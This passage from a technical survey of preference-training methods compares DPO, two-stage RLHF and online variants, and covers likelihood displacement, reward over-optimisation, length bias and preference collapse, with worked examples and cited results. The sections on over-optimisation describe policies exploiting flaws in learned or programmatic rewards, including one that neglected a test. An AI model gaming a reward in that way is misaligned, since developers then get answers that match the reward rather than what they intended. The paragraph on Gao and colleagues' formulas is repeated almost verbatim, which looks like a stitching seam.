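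Global coverage means that some constant C_global limits this ratio for every policy. Local coverage requires a limit, C_local, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. Let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that the shortfall in the penalised objective J is at most of order

C_global √ε for DPO  and  C_local √ε for two-stage RLHF

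C_local is never larger than C_global and can be much smaller.

Two-stage RLHF needs only local coverage because its reward model has a limited range. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, no policy can have an average reward more than 2R above that of the reference policy. The trained policy scores at least as well as the reference policy on the penalised objective, so its KL penalty cannot exceed this gain:

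KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R/β

DPO's implicit reward has no such limit. Suppose again that there are three responses, and that the third has zero probability under the reference policy and is not in the dataset. Let β be 0.1, and let the implicit rewards of the first two responses each be 0.1 below their values under the optimal policy. The gap between them is still correct, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. But each has only e^(−1), or 37%, of its optimal probability, and the third response receives the remaining 63%. The policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is therefore infinite, and J is minus infinity. Unlike Xu and colleagues' example, this one does not need unanimous raters or a large error in the implicit reward.

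A real language model gives every response some probability, so the KL divergence would be finite, but it could still be large. If the reference policy produced the third response once in 10^20 draws, that response alone would add about 29 to the divergence.

The guarantee for two-stage RLHF can also be weak. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 20, which would allow a policy to always give a response that the reference policy produces once in 485 million draws. In the earlier example with the overrated response D, an average squared error of 0.064 was enough to make D about 500 times more likely.

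Song and colleagues' result for online methods requires the data to cover every policy within the KL limit. They conjecture that covering the optimal policy alone would not be enough for ordinary two-stage RLHF. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write that online methods need the data to cover only the optimal policy, but Song and colleagues do not prove this.

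Shared parameters can partly make up for responses missing from the dataset. Song and colleagues consider a policy with two features, where the first response has features (1, 0), the second (½, ½) and the third (0, 1). Suppose that the reference policy is uniform, β is 1, and raters compare only the second and third responses. If the second has a reward 1 higher than the third, DPO also gives the first an implicit reward 1 higher than the second, because the two pairs differ by the same amount in each feature. The probabilities of the three responses become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. This is a large improvement if the first response is the best but a serious mistake otherwise, and it is impossible to tell which from a dataset that never compares the first response with another. Even a dataset that covers every response does not help if the policy cannot express the true reward, as in the restricted-policy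 examples.

### Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples

The infinite KL divergence suggests a simple change to DPO. Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which Song and colleagues propose, keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty that it estimates from the policy's own responses:

L = L_DPO + λ KL(π‖π_ref)

The gradient of the second term is

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ∇log π(y|x)]

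This is a REINFORCE gradient with the log-ratio as a penalty. At each step, the program samples responses from the current policy, computes their log-ratios and lowers the probability of responses whose log-ratios are high. Nobody has to label these responses, and HyPO needs neither a reward model nor a value function. Unlike ordinary DPO, however, it has to generate text during training.

In the earlier comparison of C with A, two policies had the same DPO loss of 0.313 but KL divergences of 0.08 and 1.09. With λ = 0.1, their HyPO losses are 0.321 and 0.422, so training now favours the first. The penalty also moves the optimum closer to the reference policy than β alone would, so a large λ has a drawback even when the data are good.

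Song and colleagues tested HyPO on Reddit summaries with two Pythia models, averaging over three runs:

| Model | Method | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO produced better summaries than DPO and stayed closer to the reference policy. It also drifted less than DPO when training continued for five passes through the data. Song and colleagues acknowledge that its win rate was still below PPO's.

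The results for general conversation were less clear. The experiments started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and trained only its last four layers. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO scored 8.09, almost the same as the starting model.

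### What online DPO optimises

HyPO uses fresh responses only for the penalty. Online DPO also uses them for the preference loss, which brings its gradient close to that of the penalised objective.

Draw two responses, y and y′, from the current policy. Write Δ for their true reward gap, Δ̂ for their implicit reward gap, and g for ∇log π(y|x) − ∇log π(y′|x). If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, a step of online DPO moves the parameters in the direction

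β E[(σ(Δ) − σ(Δ̂)) g]

whereas the gradient of the penalised objective is

∇J = ½ E[(Δ − Δ̂) g]

Apart from constant factors, the two differ only in the logistic function. When the gaps are close to each other,

σ(Δ) − σ(Δ̂) ≈ σ′(Δ̂)(Δ − Δ̂)

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. The slope is 0.25 at a gap of zero, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. Online DPO therefore gives too little weight to pairs whose implicit rewards are far apart.

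Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, correct for this by sampling such pairs more often. The required factor is

1/σ′(Δ̂) = 2 + e^Δ̂ + e^(−Δ̂)

Each term corresponds to a way of drawing a pair. For the 2, both responses come from the current policy. For the exponentials, one response comes from π⁺ and the other from π⁻:

π⁺(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y))

π⁻(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) exp(−r̂(x, y))

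Because r̂ is β log(π/π_ref), π⁺ exaggerates the changes that training has made so far, and π⁻ partly reverses them. For the optimal policy in the sky example, with β = 1, they are:

| Response | Current policy | π⁺ | π⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.179 | 0.037 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.292 | 0.163 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.529 | 0.801 | 0.2 |

At β = 1, π⁻ is simply the reference policy. At more usual values such as 0.1, all three distributions are much more alike.

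The exact sampler needs normalising constants that nobody can compute for a language model. The practical version, PILAF, draws half of its pairs from the current policy and half from π⁺ and π⁻. It approximates both π⁺ and π⁻ one token at a time by combining the logits of the current and reference models, using (1 + β) × current − β × reference for π⁺ and (1 − β) × current + β × reference for π⁻.

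The correction works only when the implicit gap is near the true one. Suppose two responses have equal implicit rewards. If their true gap is 1, the corrected push is (σ(1) − ½)/0.25 = 0.92, close to the 1 in the gradient of J. If the true gap is 10, the corrected push is only 2.0, a fifth of the 10 in the gradient.

Shi and colleagues prove a corresponding limit for the loss. With a suitable sampler, the gradient of the online DPO loss matches that of −J, up to a scale for each prompt and an error term. The error is proportional to the squared mistakes in the implicit gaps, multiplied by a coefficient of at most

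δ / (6√3 σ′(R + δ))

where the true rewards lie between 0 and R, and no implicit gap is wrong by more than δ. With δ = 1, raising R from 1 to 5 raises this limit from 0.9 to 39. Shi and colleagues warn that with large rewards or a poor fit, online DPO may converge badly or even diverge.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on prompts from the Helpful and Harmless dataset, with a reward model standing in for human raters. They compared PILAF with three other ways of choosing pairs. Generation cost counts the model runs needed to produce a pair, with 2 for ordinary sampling. The last two columns give J, with higher values being better:

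| Source of each pair | Generation cost | Iterative DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | 2 | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight, by implicit reward | 8 | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| One from the current policy, one from the reference | 2 | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | 3 | −12.30 | −6.42 |

(The third method also used a modified DPO loss.)

In the online runs, PILAF reached about the same reward as ordinary sampling (−4.88 against −4.96) with a lower KL divergence (15.4 against 21.5). In the iterative runs, it matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. When human labels are expensive, this saving would justify the extra generation. However, the same reward model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer the resulting models.

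Feng and colleagues also work out which comparisons are most informative when the policy can represent the true reward. A label is most informative when raters are evenly divided, because the result is then hardest to predict. The variance of the label is 0.25 for equally good responses and 0.105 for a reward gap of 2. But the two responses must also have different gradients, or the comparison will barely affect the parameters. Two nearly identical responses are therefore a poor choice, even though raters would be evenly divided.

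### PPO against DPO in 2024

Three studies from 2024 compared online and offline training on models that are now old. Their designs differ enough that they tested somewhat different things.

Xu and colleagues compared methods on dialogue and programming. For dialogue, they trained Llama 2 7B on human comparisons and scored its answers with a reward model not used in training. For programming, they trained Code Llama 34B, using test results as the reward for PPO and as the labels for iterative DPO. The APPS columns show the percentage of problems solved in five attempts. For CodeContests, the model generated 1,000 programs per problem, of which ten were submitted.

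| Method | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.611 | not tested | not tested | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

On dialogue, training DPO iteratively on fresh responses closed more than half of its gap with PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to DPO's by 42% to 30%, with the rest tied, and preferred PPO's to iterative DPO's by 36% to 28%. On programming, iterative DPO did worse than the supervised model despite fresh responses and nearly perfect labels, so the source of the responses does not fully explain DPO's weaker results. The DPO model on CodeContests often wrote meaningless code, which suggests that training had broken down.

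PPO needed careful tuning too. With a batch size of 64 and no normalisation of advantages, it scored 18.0% on the introductory APPS problems, far below the supervised model. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference policy to 44.4%. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, even the tuned version scored 29.4%, slightly less than the supervised model's 30.0%.

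An experiment on safety shows how much DPO depends on a match between its starting model and its data. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, then applied DPO to comparisons from SafeRLHF. Only 55.4% of the resulting model's answers were safe. Fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO, with a learned reward model labelling the responses, raised it to 99.9%, about the same as PPO's 99.5%. But the PPO model was much more helpful, scoring 1.69 against −2.96 for iterative DPO.

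In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a smaller difference. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with both methods on each of five preference datasets and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. For PPO, they trained the reward model on the same comparisons that DPO used and took the prompts from the same dataset. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It was 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

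The choice of data had a larger effect than the choice between DPO and PPO. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. PPO scored 62.2 on average when trained on the best of these, UltraFeedback. Replacing its 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised its score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, from 53% to 58%, but raised its overall average only to 62.8.

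### The same loss with different responses

PPO and DPO differ in both their loss and the source of their responses, so comparing them cannot show which of the two causes a difference in results. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) separated these factors in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by using IPO's squared loss for both offline and online training. The offline version used the dataset's own pairs. The online version used pairs sampled from the current policy and labelled by a preference model trained on the same dataset. They evaluated the results with a second preference model, which stood in for the true preferences.

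Tang and colleagues compared the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, since a policy that has moved further has had more opportunity to improve. On all four datasets, performance rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Online training generally did better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak, with the largest advantage on summarisation and helpfulness. The researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so better tuning does not explain the online advantage.

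They then tested several explanations for the gap. Neither wider coverage nor better responses in the dataset explained it convincingly. Ranking accuracy didn't explain it either, because the offline policies ranked pairs of responses more accurately than the online ones but wrote worse responses. The gap also persisted with larger policies and with a loss that did not contrast two responses. Offline training did improve when the dataset contained responses close to what the starting policy would write, which resembles the first stage of online training.

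These findings are in some tension with the coverage theory. Song and colleagues prove that poor coverage can make DPO fail, but their worst case need not occur in ordinary datasets. Tang and colleagues found that, on four such datasets, coverage was not enough to explain the difference. A dataset can contain a wide variety of responses and still have few like those the current policy produces, which are the ones further training would need labels for.

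### A trial from 2026

In a newer comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) ran about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with a shared code base. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved. SGRPO, a version of GRPO, trained on fresh responses, while the preference methods trained on fixed pairs of responses that the model itself had generated for GSM8K's training problems.

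| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not tested |

SGRPO scored 8.9 points higher than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters but slightly lower at 0.5 billion. Li did not test SGRPO at 7 billion, so the trial provides no evidence about online training at the size where the preference methods did best. Two other versions of GRPO scored only 39.6% and 5.2% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which shows that training on fresh responses does not guarantee good results.

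Li also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 preference losses, five times each. None was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons, and SimPO scored 11.5 points lower than DPO. From these results, Li estimates that the choice between online and offline training changes the score by about 9 points, and the choice of preference loss by about 1. SimPO is an exception to the second estimate, and the first comes from a single task and model size. On MATH, a harder test that the models had not trained on, the five methods Li compared scored within 0.54 points of one another, and SGRPO came fourth.

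Some differences in GSM8K scores reflect the format of the answers more than mathematical ability. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% when its answers had to follow the expected format, but 62.9% when the marking was more flexible. Training a model to format its answers correctly can therefore look like a large gain in reasoning.

Developers can also use both sources of responses in turn. The recipes that Lambert describes, for example, combine preference training with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Developers can then use comparisons for qualities that no program can measure, and sample as many fresh answers as their compute allows where checking is easy and reliable.

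## Side effects of each loss on the trained policy

Training on preferences can change a policy in ways that neither the raters nor the developers intended. The policy can become less likely to produce the preferred responses, the quality of its answers can rise and then fall, and its answers tend to become longer and less varied. These effects come partly from the form of the loss and partly from the data.

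### When preferred responses become less likely

The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both lose probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability.

In the sky example, a comparison of C with A always makes C more likely, because each response has its own logit. A real language model computes every token's logit from the same hidden embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Changing the embedding to favour one token therefore changes the others too. Suppose that the embedding is a single number, and that raising it by 1 lowers the logit of "Never" by 2, lowers that of "No" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If raters prefer "No" to "Never", DPO raises this number:

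| Rise in the hidden number | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.86 | 0.127 |

When a policy is trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the loss falls steadily while the policy moves towards the opposite answer, "Yes". This happens because "No" and "Never" have much in common, so the difference between their representations points away from both.

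Razin and colleagues observed the same thing in real models. They trained each model with DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers, and averaged the results over ten prompts. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained. Displacement was harmless in other cases. When Llama was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were other spellings of "yes".

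With longer responses, DPO can move probability to text that nobody would write. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that when a policy ignores word order and draws each word independently, DPO moves probability to strings made up only of the words that most distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one. Suppose the vocabulary is "yes", "no", "it" and "is", and raters prefer "yes it is" to "no it is". Training makes "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. The probability of "yes it is" rises briefly from 0.016, then falls towards zero as probability moves to "yes yes yes". *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that DPO can also move probability to a response that was already very likely before training, even if that response was not in the pair.

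Training a model with DPO to refuse unsafe requests can make it refuse fewer of them. Razin and colleagues tested this on two models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model preferred refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the pairs resembled "No" and "Never". After training, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B.

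Displacement is sometimes desirable, because if both responses in a pair are worse than what the policy already writes, the policy should produce both less often. Razin and colleagues note that DPO generally improves instruction following, so displacement is probably harmless in many such cases. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes evidence that making the preferred responses more likely does not necessarily improve a model and can make it worse.

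### Remedies for displacement

One remedy is to remove the pairs that cause the problem. Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity, the CHES score. Let S_w and S_l be the sums of the hidden embeddings over all tokens of the preferred and the rejected response. The score is

S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖²

In tests on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores showed more displacement, meaning larger falls in the preferred responses' log-probabilities, while the lowest-scoring groups showed rises. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. In the safety experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. The filter stopped working when it kept more than 15% of the pairs, so it may leave too little training data when pairs are scarce.

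Another remedy is to change the loss. DPO-Positive adds a penalty that applies when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy:

L = −log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l − λ max(0, −r̂_w))

In the "No" and "Never" example, with β = 1 and λ = 5, this loss is lowest when the probability of "No" has dropped only to 0.83. A drop to 0.53 would raise the loss to 1.60. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), the method's inventors used values of λ from 5 to 500.

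Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that the penalty in DPO-Positive is not enough. A preferred response with a probability of 0.4 can become at most 2.5 times as likely, but a rejected response can become less likely by any factor. Both changes count equally in the loss, so training can concentrate on the rejected response. If that response's probability approaches zero, the DPO-Positive loss approaches its minimum, whatever non-zero probability the preferred response has.

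Cho and colleagues' alternative, bounded DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss, π(y_l|x), with a mixture of its probabilities under the current and reference policies. With equal weights, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability, so lowering the rejected response's probability soon does little to reduce the loss. They prove for a single preference pair that, if the loss falls at every step, the preferred response keeps at least half its original probability.

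A simpler option is to add a supervised term, −α log π(y_w|x), to the DPO loss. Pang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, found this term crucial for reasoning tasks. However, at the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, it pushes up the preferred response's probability at least ten times as hard as the DPO loss does. Cho and colleagues found that, in a long training run on a small dataset, it drove the preferred responses' probabilities towards 100%, far from the reference policy.

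They compared the losses on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and on GSM8K's mathematics problems. The models are from the Qwen 2.5 family:

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with supervised term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded DPO ranked first each time, but every figure comes from a single run. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 25% has a standard error of roughly 2 points, which is as large as the gap between the best and worst methods at that size. The remedies clearly change the probabilities, but this table is weak evidence that they produce better models.

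Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, still observed pronounced displacement under DPO when they trained Gemma 2 on safety data. Their loss adds a penalty on each response separately,

β log cosh(½ log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)])

which pulls both probabilities back towards their reference values with a limited force. Across several model families, it resisted harmful requests about as well as DPO while refusing fewer harmless ones. They tuned their own method, though, and ran the others at published default settings.

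Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model has some protection against displacement. If "Yes" becomes more common, the policy samples it more often, and an accurate reward model gives it a low score. DPO on a fixed dataset never generates "Yes" during training, so nothing corrects the shift.

### Over-optimisation of a learned reward

Training against an inaccurate reward first improves the policy and then makes it worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

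Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The average gold reward R, measured from its starting value, closely followed these curves:

R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" measures how optimising a proxy reward affects the gold reward, which stands in for human judgement. It fits the gold reward as d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, and as d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2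 for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, or n is about 1,400. At n = 60,000 it has fallen to 1.16, although the proxy reward is still rising.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Random noise in the reward model would not explain the fall in quality. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward, so quality keeps improving, but more slowly than the proxy reward. For quality to fall, the errors must be worse among the responses with the highest proxy reward, like the overrated response D in the sky example.

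Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty stopped the policy from moving as far, but the gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. The penalty was therefore equivalent to stopping training early in these experiments, though they warn that this may depend heavily on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement, so a given divergence does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

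### The same rise and fall without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but quality can still peak and then decline during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports this over-optimisation with DPO, IPO and SLiC on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, consistently across different KL budgets. Like an explicit reward model, the implicit reward is estimated from limited comparisons, and lowering the loss further can increase the probability of responses that those comparisons never covered. IPO's squared loss limits the gap between the two responses in a pair, but it does not prevent this increase.

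Reducing β too far also degrades the policy's output. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that DPO's output quality collapsed on Llama 3.1 at β = 0.01. The answers were so poor that measured attack success was no longer a useful indicator of safety.

More comparisons allow a policy to move further before quality falls, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If M is the number of comparisons, K the allowed KL divergence and p the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in true reward is at most

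s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

One term in the minimum arises because a policy within a KL divergence of K is limited in how strongly it can select among responses. The other arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the policy cannot do better than the best of those.

With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, and the KL divergence needed to reach it rises from 7.1 to 13.3. Moving the policy further cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimising. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the KL budget with the logarithm of M.

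The experiments tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The data therefore support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy, and no human supplied the labels.

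Developers can also combine several reward models or use a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the reward. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which both approaches reduce over-optimisation.

All these curves are for learned rewards, and rewards from a program that checks answers may not follow them. Such a program applies its rule consistently, but a policy can still exploit the difference between that rule and what the developer wants. For example, one policy in the experiment by Yamashita and colleagues neglected one of 60 tests.

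### Why responses grow longer

Length is one of the easiest features for a policy to exploit. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that policies exploit length and style under both explicit and implicit rewards.

With a separate reward model, a small bias towards length in the comparisons can make the policy favour longer responses. If the reward model learns to add 0.2 for every 100 extra tokens, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies by e², or about 7.4, the odds of a response over an equally good one that is 100 tokens shorter. The policy-gradient loss has no term to correct this, because the bias is part of the reward.

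GRPO can favour long responses even when the reward is unbiased. DeepSeekMath's version averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over the group, so it penalises each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones. Averaging over all tokens in the group removes this difference.

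DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

r̂ = β Σ_t log [π(y_t|x, y₁…y_{t−1}) / π_ref(y_t|x, y₁…y_{t−1})]

If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.01, the implicit reward of a 400-token response rises by 4β, while that of a 100-token response rises by only β. When the preferred response is longer, a slight increase across all its tokens is therefore an easy way to lower the loss. When the rejected response is longer, a slight decrease across all tokens also lowers it. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that pairs with longer rejected responses tend to have high CHES scores.

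In the blog post *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …*, Kyunghyun Cho relays his students' reports that DPO can favour long responses even when preferred and rejected responses do not differ in length. Displacement might contribute, because every complete response ends with a token that stops generation, and lowering the probability of rejected responses can make the policy less likely to stop.

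SimPO divides a response's log-probability by its number of tokens. An increase of 0.01 per token then counts the same in short and long responses, so length alone no longer increases the implicit reward. But this normalisation applies to the training loss and does not limit how long the policy's responses can be. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Mistral 7B model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 became 69% longer with DPO and 91% longer with SimPO. With Llama 3 8B, the increases were 68% and 82%.

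SimPO's division by length may encourage longer answers in some pairs. If a 100-token response loses to a 400-token one, each token of the short response gets four times the weight of a token in the long one, including the token that ended the short response. When the short response wins, the imbalance favours stopping early instead, so the overall effect depends on the data.

How much DPO lengthens answers also depends on the starting model. When Xiao and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already wrote long answers, DPO made them only 3% longer.

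### Losses on whole responses and generation token by token

A language model writes from left to right, and its first few words strongly influence the rest. DPO and SimPO compare complete responses and give every token within a response the same weight. Xiao and colleagues call this mismatch the reward-generation gap. They find that models are most uncertain about the early tokens, and that the many later tokens dilute the early tokens' influence on the implicit reward. In a 400-token response, the first ten tokens supply only 2.5% of the terms in the reward.

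Suppose a policy begins its answer well 30% of the time and badly 70% of the time. Training makes the preferred continuation of the good beginning ten times as likely but doesn't change how often the policy begins well or badly. With β = 1, the DPO loss for the preference pair falls from 0.693 to 0.095, but most users see no improvement because the policy still begins badly 70% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues propose a remedy called POET, which cuts both responses to the length of the shorter one before training. Because lengths vary between pairs, the cuts fall at different points, and early tokens receive more of the total weight. Xiao and colleagues prove that comparing equal-length beginnings leads to the same optimal policy as comparing whole responses, provided the comparison includes the value of what would follow each beginning. Nobody can compute that value exactly, so POET leaves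 it out and assumes that the better response is also better after the cut. When they checked this assumption with a reward model, the order stayed the same in 91% to 98% of pairs.

The table shows the effect on the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate and on the average length of the answers:

| Model and loss | Win rate | Win rate with POET | Length | Length with POET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 12.9% | 24.7% | 1,569 | 1,401 |
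| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 16.9% | 28.4% | 1,644 | 1,403 |
| Mistral 7B, SimPO | 20.0% | 24.2% | 1,777 | 1,939 |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 28.0% | 33.8% | 1,777 | 1,964 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO | 65.9% | 70.4% | 1,998 | 1,615 |

Under DPO, cutting the responses also removes any advantage from having more tokens, which could explain why the answers became shorter. Some of the gain may come from correcting this length bias. But SimPO also improved, even though its answers grew longer, so the correction cannot explain all of the gain.

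The result in the last row depends heavily on the choice of measure. Without the adjustment for length, Llama 3 8B Instruct's win rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2% with POET, and its Arena-Hard score fell from 36.3% to 29.1%.

Offline training can lower its loss by making a good continuation more likely after an opening that the policy rarely produces. Reinforcement learning is less exposed to this problem because it scores complete responses that the policy generates. If most of them begin badly, most of the scores are low, and the gradient also changes the probabilities of the early tokens.

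### Loss of variety and preference collapse

A policy trained for high reward tends to give similar answers to the same prompt. In SQL experiments by Li and colleagues, for instance, GRPO improved accuracy on the first attempt but reduced the share of problems solved within 16 attempts.

When raters disagree, concentration also affects whose preferences the policy reflects. In the extreme case, according to Raheja and Pochhi, maximising reward without a KL penalty makes the policy always produce the highest-reward response, so minority preferences disappear. Jiancong Xiao and colleagues, who named this preference collapse in 2024, argue that adding a KL penalty does not solve the problem.

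Whether collapse occurs under a KL penalty depends on β and the reference policy. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer X to Y and 40% prefer Y to X. The fitted rewards differ by log 1.5, so the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of X against Y by 1.5^(1/β):

| β | X's share, starting from 50% | X's share, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 32% |
| 1 | 60% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 49% |
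| 0.1 | 98% | 96% |

When raters split 60–40 between two responses, a policy trained with β = 0.1 almost always gives the one the majority prefers. At β = 5, the policy mostly repeats the reference policy's preferences, even if these favour the minority. At β = 1, it reproduces the 60–40 split if the reference policy gives both responses equally often, but in general it matches the raters' split only if β and the reference policy happen to combine to produce it.

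DPO has the same optimum when many raters label each pair, but a single label per pair records no minority votes.

The proposed remedy is to replace the KL penalty with a reward for randomness:

maximise E[r(x, y) − log π(y|x)]

The optimal policy is then proportional to e^r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this policy produces X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time, matching how often the raters chose each. This is the preference distribution from the density view. Like other losses that drop π_ref, this one needs some way to exclude nonsensical strings in practice.

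The main objection to training a policy to match people's choices is that this is a different goal from giving them good answers. If raters sometimes choose a wrong answer by mistake, there is no reason for the policy to reproduce those choices.

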